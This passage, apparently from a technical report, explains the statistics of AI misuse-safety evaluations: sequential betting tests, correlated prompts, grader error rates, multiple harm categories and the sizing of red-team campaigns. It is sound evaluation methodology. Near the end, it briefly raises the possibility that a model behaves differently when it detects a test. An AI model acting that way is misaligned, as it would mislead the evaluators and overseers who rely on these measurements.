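*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that the null hypothesis of a betting test restricts only the average outcome of the next observation given everything before it. Betting tests are therefore sometimes described as free of any independence assumption. But a 1% failure rate over a pool of prompts doesn't mean that each prompt has a 1% chance of failure given the earlier results. If the developer sends ten paraphrases of one request in a row and the first nine answers are harmless, the tenth has much less than a 1% chance of being a failure, so the bet on it is no longer fair.

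The same problem arises in tests of multi-step tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden coin toss determines whether every step of a task succeeds. If the toss produces success 1% of the time, each step succeeds 1% of the time on average. A two-step task then also succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as with independent steps. The paper's bound therefore needs a limit on the success probability that holds after every possible history. *agent-risk* (2026), which uses a sequential test on live AI agents, likewise limits false certification when every episode's harm probability is at or above the threshold.

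If the ransomware prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier beta-binomial calculation, a model with a 1% failure rate would produce 373 harmless answers in a row 7.2% of the time, which already exceeds the 5% limit. Placing one bet per family, on the share of its ten answers that fail, fixes this for any correlation within families, as long as the families are independent draws. But even the boldest such bet requires 299 families without a failure, or 2,990 answers, because it allows for the possibility that all ten answers in a family are always the same. A developer willing to assume the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1 needed only 430 prompts.

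Simulation can help choose between these options. A program can run the betting test on clustered answers at several levels of correlation, and record how often a safe model passes, the average number of prompts, and the number of prompts that 95% of runs stay below. The simulations should include failure rates between 0.2% and 1%, since sequential tests tend to run longest there. Wald's test, for example, averages 497 prompts at 0.3%, more than at 0.2% or 1%. If the betting rule guarantees the false-pass limit, the reviewer has to trust the simulation only for power and the number of prompts, where a mistake is less dangerous.

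### What a short test leaves out

A trial that stops early provides less information about safety, secondary outcomes and particular groups of patients. The FDA's draft therefore recommends scheduling the first look late enough to collect sufficient evidence on these. It also says that stopping for success typically requires an effect that is both large and statistically convincing.

A misuse evaluation has the same problem. If a tenth of the ransomware prompts are in one language, a model certified after 373 harmless answers has answered only about 37 prompts in that language, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 7.8%. A developer who cares about individual languages could require a minimum number of prompts in each before stopping, which wouldn't weaken an anytime-valid guarantee.

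The draft also notes that adaptive designs may not be worthwhile when patients enrol quickly relative to the time needed to measure their outcomes. AI evaluations are often in this situation, because a developer can collect hundreds of answers within minutes. Stopping early therefore saves little if an AI model grades the answers, but much more if chemists or security experts have to read each one. Some answers will still be waiting for grades when the test stops. In the equivalent situation in a clinical trial, the FDA wants results from both the interim analysis and the complete data.

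The draft also recommends that an independent committee review the interim results, because people who know them may change how they conduct the trial. In an AI evaluation, the people who write the remaining prompts or adjust the grader's instructions probably shouldn't see the running total, because they could change the test without meaning to.

### Choosing prompts to estimate a rate

An evaluator with a large pool of prompts may need fewer labels if they concentrate on the prompts whose results are hardest to predict. This makes the raw failure rate misleading, so the evaluator weights each result in inverse proportion to its prompt's chance of being selected. If a prompt was five times as likely as usual to be chosen, its result counts one fifth as much.

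Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose all of a model's failures come from a known tenth of the prompt pool, where it fails 10% of the time. Sampling only from that tenth estimates the overall 1% failure rate with one eleventh of the variance of sampling from the whole pool with the same number of samples. But if the developer is wrong about where the failures are, the estimate will miss some of them, so well-designed methods give every prompt some chance of selection.

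Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use the results of earlier models to choose which questions to ask a new one. Their method predicts the new model's chance of success on every question, favours questions whose outcome is uncertain or whose answers would improve the predictions, and updates after each answer. They tested it with records of 4,400 models on about 21,600 benchmark questions, using the older half of the models as history and the newer half as test cases. When the historical records were complete, the method was as precise as a random sample four to five times as large, and its 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

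This method uses earlier results to choose questions but not to stop early, because the number of questions is fixed beforehand. It also depends on having useful earlier results. When there were none for the target benchmark, borrowing information from another benchmark gave at most a 1.32-fold gain, and Wu and colleagues expect no gain without any such information. The intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is risky at failure rates near zero. Wu and colleagues tried one standard way to get an exact guarantee, but with 1,200 questions it gave a margin of error of 1.57, which is larger than the entire 0-to-1 scale.

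*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) adds the freedom to stop at any time. It uses the same kind of predictions but builds confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. In its experiments on synthetic data, no rule for choosing questions was best everywhere, and random selection was often competitive. One reason is that a method that rarely selects certain questions must give them large weights when it does. Betting tests must then place smaller bets to keep their wealth from going negative, which slows them down. Random selection may therefore be a sensible default for a developer without good records from similar models.

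*CELEUS* (2026) combines weighted selection with a stand-in model that takes little compute and predicts the results of untested prompts. It stops testing when the 95% interval is five percentage points wide. On three public benchmarks, this took 54% to 62% fewer labels than a betting method with random selection (3,242 instead of 8,144 on MMLU). *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that such a stand-in can be smaller than the model under test and does not need updating during testing.

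*CELEUS* also tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which groups similar questions and revises the groups as results come in. In an artificial setting designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, compared with 2% to 3% for the betting methods. Leaving out the weights biased the estimated error rate by one to two percentage points, which would be at least as large as the developer's threshold.

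The label savings don't carry over directly to certification at 1%, because an interval five points wide is too wide to be useful there. *CELEUS* also adds a margin for the difference between its pool and the wider population. With the paper's settings, that margin alone is larger than the 0.8-point gap between the developer's 0.2% and the 1% threshold, unless the pool has more than about 34,000 independent prompts.

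### Searching for a weak spot

Zhou and colleagues instead ask whether the model performs badly on any sizeable group of inputs. An auditor picks a group, tests one input from it, and uses the result to choose the next group. Because the auditor searches for groups where the model performs badly, the data can't be used to estimate its average performance, but they can support two other conclusions.

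The auditor can conclude that the model has a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of the total (5% in the experiments) and on which the model scores below a threshold. The null hypothesis is that no such group exists. If so, every group the auditor might pick meets the threshold, so no sequence of bets has a positive expected return, and the limit of 1/α applies however the auditor chooses groups.

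The auditor can also conclude that the model has passed this audit. To do so, the auditor must reject the null hypothesis that the search will settle on a failing group within *m* tests, where *m* is a budget set in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can provide useful evidence against this hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the auditor might always succeed on the next attempt. Their procedure therefore starts betting against the hypothesis only at test *m*.

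A trial of the method used 448 science questions with artificial success rates, and chemistry was the weak area in some versions. The threshold was 85%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor, which had to learn which questions were hard, did best with a method that adjusts its bets and allows for a learning period. Auditors that sampled evenly across known groups, or learned from an earlier batch, often missed the weakness, and the model then passed.

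A second experiment used the method to audit a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human readers ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor came to sample the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency.

The small samples were enough partly because the weaknesses were severe. In the worst version, the model got only 25% to 40% of the chemistry questions right. Showing that a misuse category exceeds a 1% failure rate can also take few answers. A bet that the true rate is 20% multiplies the wealth by 20 after each failure and by 0.81 after each harmless answer, so two failures in the first 16 answers are enough. Passing an audit is much weaker evidence unless the auditor is good at finding weaknesses. A developer can measure the auditor's skill by planting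 weaknesses of known size in artificial results, as Zhou and colleagues did, and counting how often the auditor finds them within the budget.

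## Several categories of harm and imperfect graders

Developers usually test many categories of harm at once, such as Anthropic's 16 policy areas. Finding one weak category requires different statistics from certifying every category. Tightening the significance level, the common advice for studies that run several tests, is necessary for some safety claims but would only waste prompts for others.

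### Safe in every category

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the model's failure rate is below 1% in each of ten categories of misuse, each with its own prompts. The developer tests each category at the usual 5% level and certifies the model only if it passes all ten tests. This procedure needs no correction for multiple testing, because a model that is unsafe in just one category passes that category's test at most 5% of the time, however well it does in the other nine.

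FDA's final guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), gives the same rule for co-primary endpoints, which are outcomes that must all succeed. Requiring success on all of them reduces power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has a 64% chance on both, so the guidance suggests planning for about 90% on each. With ten independent categories, a 90% chance of passing each gives only a 35% chance of passing them all. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires 97.8% on each.

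This is why the developer's model, which fails on 0.2% of prompts, had only a 24% chance of passing all ten 628-prompt tests. The smallest binomial test that this model passes at least 97.8% of the time has 1,049 prompts and allows five failures. The developer therefore needs 10,490 prompts for ten categories, compared with 628 for one category.

Loosening each test could recover the lost power, but it would make it easier for a model that is unsafe in only one category to pass. Suppose there are ten independent tests, each with a 74% chance of a false pass. A model that is unsafe in every category would pass all ten only 5% of the time, but a model that is unsafe in one category and perfect in the rest would pass 74% of the time. The FDA calls loosening the significance level for co-primary endpoints unacceptable, even from 5% to 6% or 7%.

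The FDA also advises against using more than two co-primary endpoints unless they are clinically very important. Combination vaccines are an obvious exception, because the trial usually has to show protection against each pathogen. An AI developer is in a similar position, since dropping a category of harm from the test doesn't stop people from misusing the model in that way.

The developer could instead pool all the prompts and test one overall failure rate, which the FDA would call a composite endpoint. That needs only 628 prompts, but it can hide a high failure rate in one category. A model that fails 5% of the time in one category and never in the other nine has an overall rate of 0.5%, so a certificate for the pooled rate would be correct but would not reveal the problem. The FDA considers composites informative when their components are of similar importance, but even then it wants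 each component reported.

### Separate certificates, and alarms about a new model

Suppose the developer runs the same ten tests but publishes a certificate for each category the model passes. A model at the 1% threshold in all ten would have up to a 40% chance of earning at least one false certificate. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer can use the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each test then uses a 0.5% level, and a zero-failure test needs 528 prompts instead of 299.

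The same applies to a comparison with an older model. If the new model is no worse in any of ten categories, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Testing each category at the 0.5% level corrects for this, but it raises the number of prompts per model needed to distinguish failure rates of 0.5% and 1% from 3,679 to 6,949 in each category.

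Holm's procedure never detects fewer changes than Bonferroni and can detect more. The developer sorts the ten p-values (a p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and compares the smallest with 0.05/10. If it is below that limit, the developer compares the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its limit. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.0053, 0.006 and 0.03. Bonferroni would detect a change in one category, while Holm would detect changes in three. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, however the categories are correlated.

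The correction for multiple testing has to cover every test the developer ran, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas's leaderboard analysis therefore applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of models, not only the eight pairs adjacent on the leaderboard.

Fixed-order testing avoids dividing the 5%. The developer ranks the categories beforehand, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The chance of any false certificate stays below 5%, because a false certificate requires the first unsafe category in the list to pass its own test. The drawback is that one bad result ends the process. In an FDA example, a trial's first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and its second has 0.001, but the second doesn't count because the first failed. With 628-prompt tests, a model with a 0.2% failure rate in every category would reach and pass the third category 65%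 of the time and the tenth 24% of the time. Fixed order makes the most sense if a few categories matter much more than the others.

When there are several tests, Lee and colleagues distinguish per-comparison, disjunctive and conjunctive power. Suppose a new model is worse in three categories and each test independently has a 50% chance of detecting it, which is the per-comparison power. The disjunctive power, the chance of detecting at least one of the three, is 87.5%. The conjunctive power, the chance of detecting all three, is 12.5%. A developer who would delay a release over any deterioration should plan for disjunctive power, while one who has promised to list every category that got worse needs conjunctive power. Certifying every category also depends on conjunctive power. *A Preplanned Multi‐Stage Platform Trial for Discovering Multiple Superior Treatments* proves, for its own trial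 design, that conjunctive power is lowest when every treatment has exactly the smallest effect worth finding. Similarly, a plan that works for a 0.2% failure rate in all ten categories works for any safer model.

False alarms are also less harmful here than in drug approval, where the correction stops companies from claiming benefits that don't exist. A false alarm about misuse leads to another test, while a missed deterioration could reach the public. The developer could therefore test all ten categories at the uncorrected 5% level and retest the flagged ones on fresh prompts, again at 5%. If nothing has changed, the chance that any of the ten categories is flagged in both rounds is about 2.5%. The developer should plan the retest beforehand and give each round about 90% power, because two rounds at 80% would find a real deterioration only 64% of the time.

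### Correlated categories

The power figures above assume independent results. Huang, Li and Martin (2021), in *Simplification or simulation*, measured the effect of correlation by redesigning an eczema trial that recorded symptoms at three time points. When the treatment had to work at all three, a simple calculation that assumed independence gave 91 patients per group for 90% power. In simulations, 91 patients per group gave 90.5% power when the correlation between time points was 0.2 and 93.4% when it was 0.8.

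When success at any one of the three times was enough, the simple calculation gave 86 patients. With that many, the simulated power was 99.6% at a correlation of 0.2 and 95.7% at 0.8, and at the lower correlation 46 patients would have been enough. Huang and colleagues attribute the excess to the Bonferroni correction and to ignoring correlation. But the simulated significance level for each test was 0.0173, barely above the Bonferroni level of 0.0167, and power was highest when the correlation was weakest. Most of the excess must come from giving each endpoint 90% power on its own when only one had to succeed.

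Medical endpoints are correlated because the same patients contribute to all of them. A misuse prompt usually belongs to a single category, so for a given model the results in different categories are independent unless something in the test connects them, such as shared jailbreak templates. Suppose the developer uses the same 628 templates for the requests in every category. If a template that works in one category works in all of them, the ten tests pass or fail together, and the 0.2% model passes all ten 87% of the time. If a template's success in one category is unrelated to its success in the others, the model passes all ten 24% of the time.

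Real templates probably lie between these cases, and the developer would have to simulate to find the power. The program draws an effect for each template, applies it in all ten categories, and adds any clustering within a category. The simulation is needed only for the power, because requiring every category to pass limits false certificates under any correlation.

*Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends Bonferroni for calculating the sample size of trials with correlated outcomes, because it is easy to apply and isn't too conservative up to a correlation of about 0.6. More powerful methods such as Hochberg's, which starts from the largest p-value, may need simulation to calculate sample size because their thresholds depend on the data. The FDA also describes resampling methods that use the observed correlation to gain power, but says they usually need large samples. A test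 with two or three failures per category has too little data to estimate how failures are correlated.

### What a grader's mistakes do to the failure rate

The calculations so far assume correct labels. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

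Suppose the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the developer's model fails 0.2% of the time, the grader flags 1.18% of its answers, of which 0.18 percentage points are real failures and 0.998 are harmless answers. This is above the 1% threshold, so a larger test makes the model more likely to fail. The model passes the 628-prompt test 2.1% of the time, compared with 87% with a perfect grader. It passes a 1,941-prompt test that allows 12 failures 0.9% of the time.

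When failures are rare, nearly all the answers are harmless, so the grader's specificity matters far more than in an ordinary benchmark. Even at 99.9% specificity, the model passes the 628-prompt test only 74% of the time, and passes all of ten such tests only 5% of the time. Low sensitivity makes false passes more likely. A grader that never flags a harmless answer but misses a tenth of real failures raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.9%.

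### How often safety graders are wrong

Recent checks against human labels have found graders much less accurate than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending AI models that take audio input, compared an AI grader with people on 500 answers. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 answers that people called unsafe, a sensitivity of 98%, and 43 of the 314 that they called safe, a specificity of 86%. At those rates, it would flag 13.9% of the answers from the developer's model, where only 0.2% are unsafe.

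*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) understates its grader's error rates because it divides both kinds of error by all 270 graded answers. It reports a false positive rate of 3.7% (10 answers) and a false negative rate of 9.6% (26 answers), and concludes that the grader misses one violation in ten. The false positives should be divided by the number of harmless answers, and the false negatives by the number of violations. The reported precision of 94.4% implies about 75 harmless answers and 195 violations, so both error rates are about 13%.

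Other kinds of content can be harder still to grade. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 AI graders on conversations between people and AI companions. The graders wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23%. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a crude detector that searched for fixed phrases erred in the other direction, labelling under 1% of answers unsafe and missing most of the unsafe ones. The choice of grader can change a result dramatically. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported that one type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under an AI grader.

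*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports what looks like the worst result. Its human labellers checked 6,642 answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. That 22% is the grader's precision, which can be low even if its specificity is excellent. For example, one attack in the study sampled up to 10,000 answers per request. If all 10,000 were harmless, a grader with 99.9% specificity would still flag about ten. The paper also concludes that other graders do only slightly better than a coin flip, but it tested them on the same flagged answers, which leave out the refusals that are easy to grade. It did not label any unflagged answers, so it cannot show how many harmful answers the first grader missed.

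For the same reason, the developer shouldn't copy a specificity of 86% into the simulation. These studies often used answers that were difficult to grade or oversampled harmful ones. A well-defended model mostly gives flat refusals, and a grader should rarely mistake those for help with ransomware. The developer needs the grader's specificity on the tested model's own answers, which published studies don't provide.

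Agreement scores don't provide it either. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between its AI grader and a person on 185 answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless answers. A grader that labels 93% of each kind correctly has a kappa of 0.86 when half the answers are harmful, but only 0.20 when 1% are.

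People's labels are also uncertain. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers and settled their disagreements, but still called 108 of the answers ambiguous. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132. The study deliberately included many answers on which automated graders disagreed, so both figures make grading look harder than it usually is. The developer should decide before the test whether partial help counts as a failure, since more labels cannot settle that.

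### Reviewing the flagged answers by hand

Having people check every flagged answer removes the false flags, apart from reviewers' mistakes. At 99% specificity, they need to review only about 1.2% of answers from a model with a 0.2% failure rate. The grader will still miss some failures, but the developer can allow for this by using more prompts. If the grader catches at least 90% of real failures, a model at the 1% threshold has a confirmed failure rate of at least 0.9%. A test of 698 prompts that allows two confirmed failures then keeps that model's chance of passing below 5%. The 0.2% model passes 87% of the time, and people review about eight of its answers per test on average.

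This plan depends heavily on the grader's sensitivity. If it catches only 70% of failures, the chance of a false pass is 13%. The plan also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly confirm one false flag in 20, the safe model's chance of passing falls to 78%.

One way to check the grader's sensitivity is to label a random sample of the unflagged answers, but 299 labels with no failures only show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers are failures, and 1% was already the test's threshold. A developer who assumes nothing about the grader would have to allow for it missing every failure, and so would need at least 299 such labels. With that much labelling, it may be reasonable to have people label all 628 answers in the original test instead.

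A collection of known failures is more informative. If the grader flags all of 29 independent examples, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90%. A grader with 98% sensitivity would flag all 29 only 56% of the time, so it would be better to use a somewhat larger collection and allow a miss or two. The examples would mostly have to come from weaker models or from the same model without its safeguards. A safer model's rare failures may be subtler, and the check would then overstate the grader's sensitivity. A small random sample of unflagged answers is still worth labelling to catch gross mistakes, such as a grader that can't read one of the languages.

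### Correcting the rate for known errors

If the developer knows the error rates, it can solve the flagged-rate equation for *p*:

*p* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For a flagged rate of 1.178%, this gives (0.01178 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI graders. The correction removes the bias but not the noise from false flags. A model at the 1% threshold has a flagged rate of 1.89%, so the developer has to distinguish 1.18% from 1.89% instead of 0.2% from 1%. That takes about 1,900 prompts, three times as many as with a perfect grader, even if the error rates are known exactly.

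In practice people have to estimate them. If the true specificity is 98.9% and the developer uses 99%, the corrected rate is 0.31% instead of the true 0.2%. Measuring a specificity near 99% to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.99 × 0.01/0.001², or about 38,000 human-labelled harmless answers. None of the studies above had nearly that many. Even if *SARSteer*'s grader had made no mistakes on its 314 harmless answers, its false positive rate could still have been 0.95%.

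Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which shows where the labels should go. If people label *m*₀ harmless answers and *m*₁ failures, and the grader labels *n* test answers, the variance is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²,

where *f* is the flagged rate, *s*₀ the specificity and *s*₁ the sensitivity. Because *p* is small, uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters. At the 1% threshold, the best division is about 33 harmless answers for every failure. The paper suggests finding the division from a pilot with about ten answers of each kind, but a grader with 99% specificity would make no mistakes on ten harmless answers 90% of the time, so this developer would need a much larger pilot.

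Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test. They convert the 1% threshold into a flagged rate, here 1.89%, and lower it to allow for uncertainty in both the test and the estimated error rates. They also derive a condition for when this test beats using the human labels alone. In the running example, the squared difference between the grader's true and false positive rates would have to exceed 7.1, but it is 0.79. Even with unlimited grading, the developer would need roughly 1,700 human labels on randomly chosen answers, compared with 628 for a test without the grader. A grader that caught every failure would need a specificity of about 99.8% to be worth using in this test.

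Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that the method is guaranteed to control false passes in finite samples, but their theorem contains error terms that shrink only as the numbers of labelled failures and harmless answers grow. Among 628 random answers from the safe model, people would find one or two failures, so the guarantee would be very weak. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact methods for future versions. Their illustration uses a 25% threshold, where a cheap grader is far more helpful.

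### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many labels from the grader with a few from people, without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose the grader flags 1.2% of 100,000 answers. People label a random 1,000 of them and find two failures, but the grader flagged 12 of the same 1,000. The grader therefore overstated the failure rate in that sample by one percentage point, and subtracting this from 1.2% gives an estimate of 0.2%. A refined version gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative.

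*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how many human labels this saves. With enough automated labels, the fraction saved is roughly *R*², the squared correlation between the automated labels and the human ones. In one example, a classifier that distinguished two types of pancreas cell had an *R*² of 0.98 and reduced the expert labels needed from 785 to 306. The saving was less than 98% because only 500 cells had automated labels alone. In another example, estimating how many skin images showed melanoma, the best classifier reduced the number only from 1,334 to 1,296. The saving was small, even though the classifier ranked the images reasonably well, because only 1.8% of them showed melanoma.

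Misuse failures are rarer still. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, their formula gives an *R*² of 0.14 for a model that fails 0.2% of the time and 0.42 for one that fails 1% of the time. Certification has to distinguish these two models, so it would need about 360 to 540 human labels instead of 628. The formula assumes approximately normal estimates, which is doubtful with only one or two failures, so the developer should simulate the plan before relying on it.

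Chen and colleagues note that when both labels are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method does better in large samples. This limit applies when people label a random sample of answers. Reviewing every flagged answer needs far fewer labels because failures are likely to be concentrated there, but it depends on knowing the grader's sensitivity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the labelled answers come from another model or another mix of prompts. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased in that case, provided the grader is equally accurate on the labelled answers and the test answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that grader accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the type of harm, so the developer should label answers from the actual test whenever possible.

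### Human labels as a second sample size

The developer therefore has to choose both the number of prompts and the number of human labels. The plans below are for one category and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Each is designed to give at most 5% false passes and at least an 80% chance of certifying the 0.2% model.

| Plan | Prompts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| People label every answer | 628 | 628 |
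| Grader alone, error rates known exactly | about 1,900 | none during the test |
| Grader, error rates estimated from random answers | very many | about 1,700 |
| Prediction-powered inference | very many | about 360 to 540 |
| People review every flag, sensitivity known to be at least 90% | 698 | about 8 |

The last plan clearly needs the least human review if a credible check of the grader's sensitivity already exists. It also works well for several categories. To have an 81% chance of certifying all ten, the developer needs 1,166 prompts in each category and can allow up to five confirmed failures in each. People would review about 137 answers in total, instead of 10,490 if they labelled everything. However, the grader's sensitivity has to be at least 90% in every category, so the developer needs known failures from each one to check it.

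The simulation can search over both sample sizes together:

```
for each number of prompts n and of extra human labels m:
    repeat many times:
        for each category:
            truth  = draw n answers, each a failure or harmless
            flags  = apply the grader's error rates to truth
            labels = human labels on every flag and on m unflagged answers
            passed = planned_analysis(flags, labels)
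        count a success if every category passed
    record the success rate and the cost of prompts and labels
```

With one category, *m* set to zero and reviewers who make no mistakes, the program should reproduce the 87% chance of passing at 698 prompts. The developer can then add what the exact calculation leaves out. The grader is likely to make the same mistake on every paraphrase of a request, so the program should cluster its errors too. If the error rates come from a small set of labelled answers, each run should draw them from a plausible range and use the same draw in related categories, because a grader that misreads one type of cautious answer will probably do so in several categories.

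The developer can also choose how many people label each answer. Homan, Wein and colleagues found in *How Many Raters Do You Need?* that comparing two similar models takes more raters than studies normally use. The developer could have one person review each flag and ask for a second opinion only when the verdict would decide whether the model passes, but the plan and the simulation must include that rule from the start. If the developer asks for second opinions only on confirmed failures, the second reviewers can remove failures from the count but never add them, which makes a false pass more likely.

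## Sizing red-team campaigns and trials with human participants

A developer can collect thousands of answers to prompts, but a red-team exercise may have only a few campaigns, and the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices had 153 participants. With samples this small, a mistake about what counts as one observation can change the conclusion.

### One campaign is one trial

The messages in a campaign are linked, so if an expert starts with a bad plan or lacks some knowledge, a hundred messages may all fail for the same reason. Counting them as a hundred independent trials gives an upper bound of 3.0%, at 95% confidence, on the chance that a message succeeds. If they are counted as one failed campaign, the upper bound on the chance that a new campaign succeeds is 95% at the same confidence level, which is almost no information. Getting that bound below 50% takes five campaigns with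 no successes, and getting it below 10% takes 29.

Kaur defines an independent repetition as running the whole procedure again from the start, with no shared state and with a different operator or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. Changing the operator matters because people differ in skill. Suppose half of all operators would succeed in 90% of their campaigns against a certain unsafe model, and the other half in 10%. The chance that all ten campaigns fail is 0.1% if ten operators run one each, 8.7% if two operators run five each, and 17% if one operator runs all ten.

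Operators also have to keep their notes to themselves. A second campaign that starts from the first one's notes is a continuation of it, so the two should count as one, even though sharing notes may well help a team find more failures.

### How well a campaign separates safe models from unsafe ones

A failed campaign is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model. Kaur writes *q*₁ for a campaign's chance of success against an unsafe model and *q*₀ for its chance against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁). Kaur reports this factor in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

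With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of 9, or 3.17 bits. A prompt test comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.85, each failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, for a total of 2.92 bits after five failed campaigns. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real red team.

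Counting bits understates how bad the second procedure is. An acceptable model would survive five such campaigns only about once in 13,000 attempts, so the developer would almost never see that evidence. Distinguishing a campaign success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.85, with at most 5% false passes and 80% power, takes about 250 campaigns. The first procedure meets the same error limits with two campaigns. If the developer certifies a model only when both campaigns fail, an unsafe model passes 1% of the time and an acceptable one 81% of the time.

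Both procedures succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so they look equally good on attack success rate alone. A red team that breaks every model it tests has shown skill, but its success against a new model doesn't show whether that model is worse than the others.

### Positive controls

To measure *q*₁, the red team needs a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

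Testing the control can take more campaigns than testing the model itself. With two campaigns against the model, the false-pass limit of 5% holds only if *q*₁ is at least 78%. Twelve successes in twelve campaigns against the control would show this with 95% confidence. A team with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all twelve only 28% of the time, so it would probably need more than twelve. However, the developer can reuse the result for later models if the team and its methods stay the same.

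Almost any red team would look effective against a model with no safeguards, so a model that is only just unsafe is a better control. Kaur adds that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, and the control would then overstate the team's chances against that model. The other rate, *q*₀, is harder to measure because someone must first decide that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which understates the evidence from a failed campaign.

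Readers can learn little from a success rate alone. In Anthropic's exploit exercise, for example, testers succeeded in four of ten sessions. Even if the sessions were independent campaigns, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 12% to 74%. To interpret the rate, a reader would also need to know how the same testers fared against models of known safety.

### Time limits and differences in skill

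*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-team exercises and methods and reports that exercises last from thirty minutes to two weeks. A longer campaign is more likely to succeed against both unsafe and acceptable models.

Suppose operators take an average of 10 hours to get a first failure from an unsafe model and 200 hours from an acceptable one, and that their chance of success is the same in every hour. An unsafe model then goes 30 hours without a failure 5.0% of the time, and an acceptable one does so 86% of the time, so a 30-hour campaign would meet the developer's usual targets. Longer campaigns also make each success less informative. A success within 10 hours is 13 times as likely with the unsafe model as with the acceptable one, but a success within 100 hours is only 2.5 times as likely. A report of a successful campaign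 should therefore state the time limit and how long the success took.

Under these assumptions, only the total number of hours matters. That changes if operators differ in skill or need time to learn. The table uses the two teams from Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter, each working 50 hours in total. It gives the chance that neither kind of campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model.

| Assumption about the operators | Fifty testers, one hour each | Five experts, ten hours each |
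|---|---|---|
| All take 10 hours on average | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Half never succeed, the rest take 5 hours on average | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| As above, but nobody can succeed in the first two hours | 100% | 7.8% |

The best way to divide the hours therefore depends on facts that the developer has to estimate from earlier exercises. A simulation can combine them:

```
repeat many times:
    for each operator:
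        skill = draw from the assumed spread of skill
        for each campaign by this operator:
            t = draw the time to first failure, given skill and model
            found = (t is below the time limit)
    certify the model if no campaign found a failure
```

The developer would run this for both kinds of model and compare different numbers of operators and hours.

Time limits also complicate the analysis, because a campaign that runs out of time shows only that success would have taken longer than the limit. If the chance of success is constant over time, and operators would need 10 hours on average but stop after 10, the successful campaigns last only 4.2 hours on average. Averaging those alone would make the model look much easier to break than it is. Under the same assumption, dividing the total hours of all campaigns by the number of successes gives a better estimate. Medical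 researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and often use Kaplan–Meier curves, which count each unfinished case until observation stopped.

### Failures that nobody has found yet

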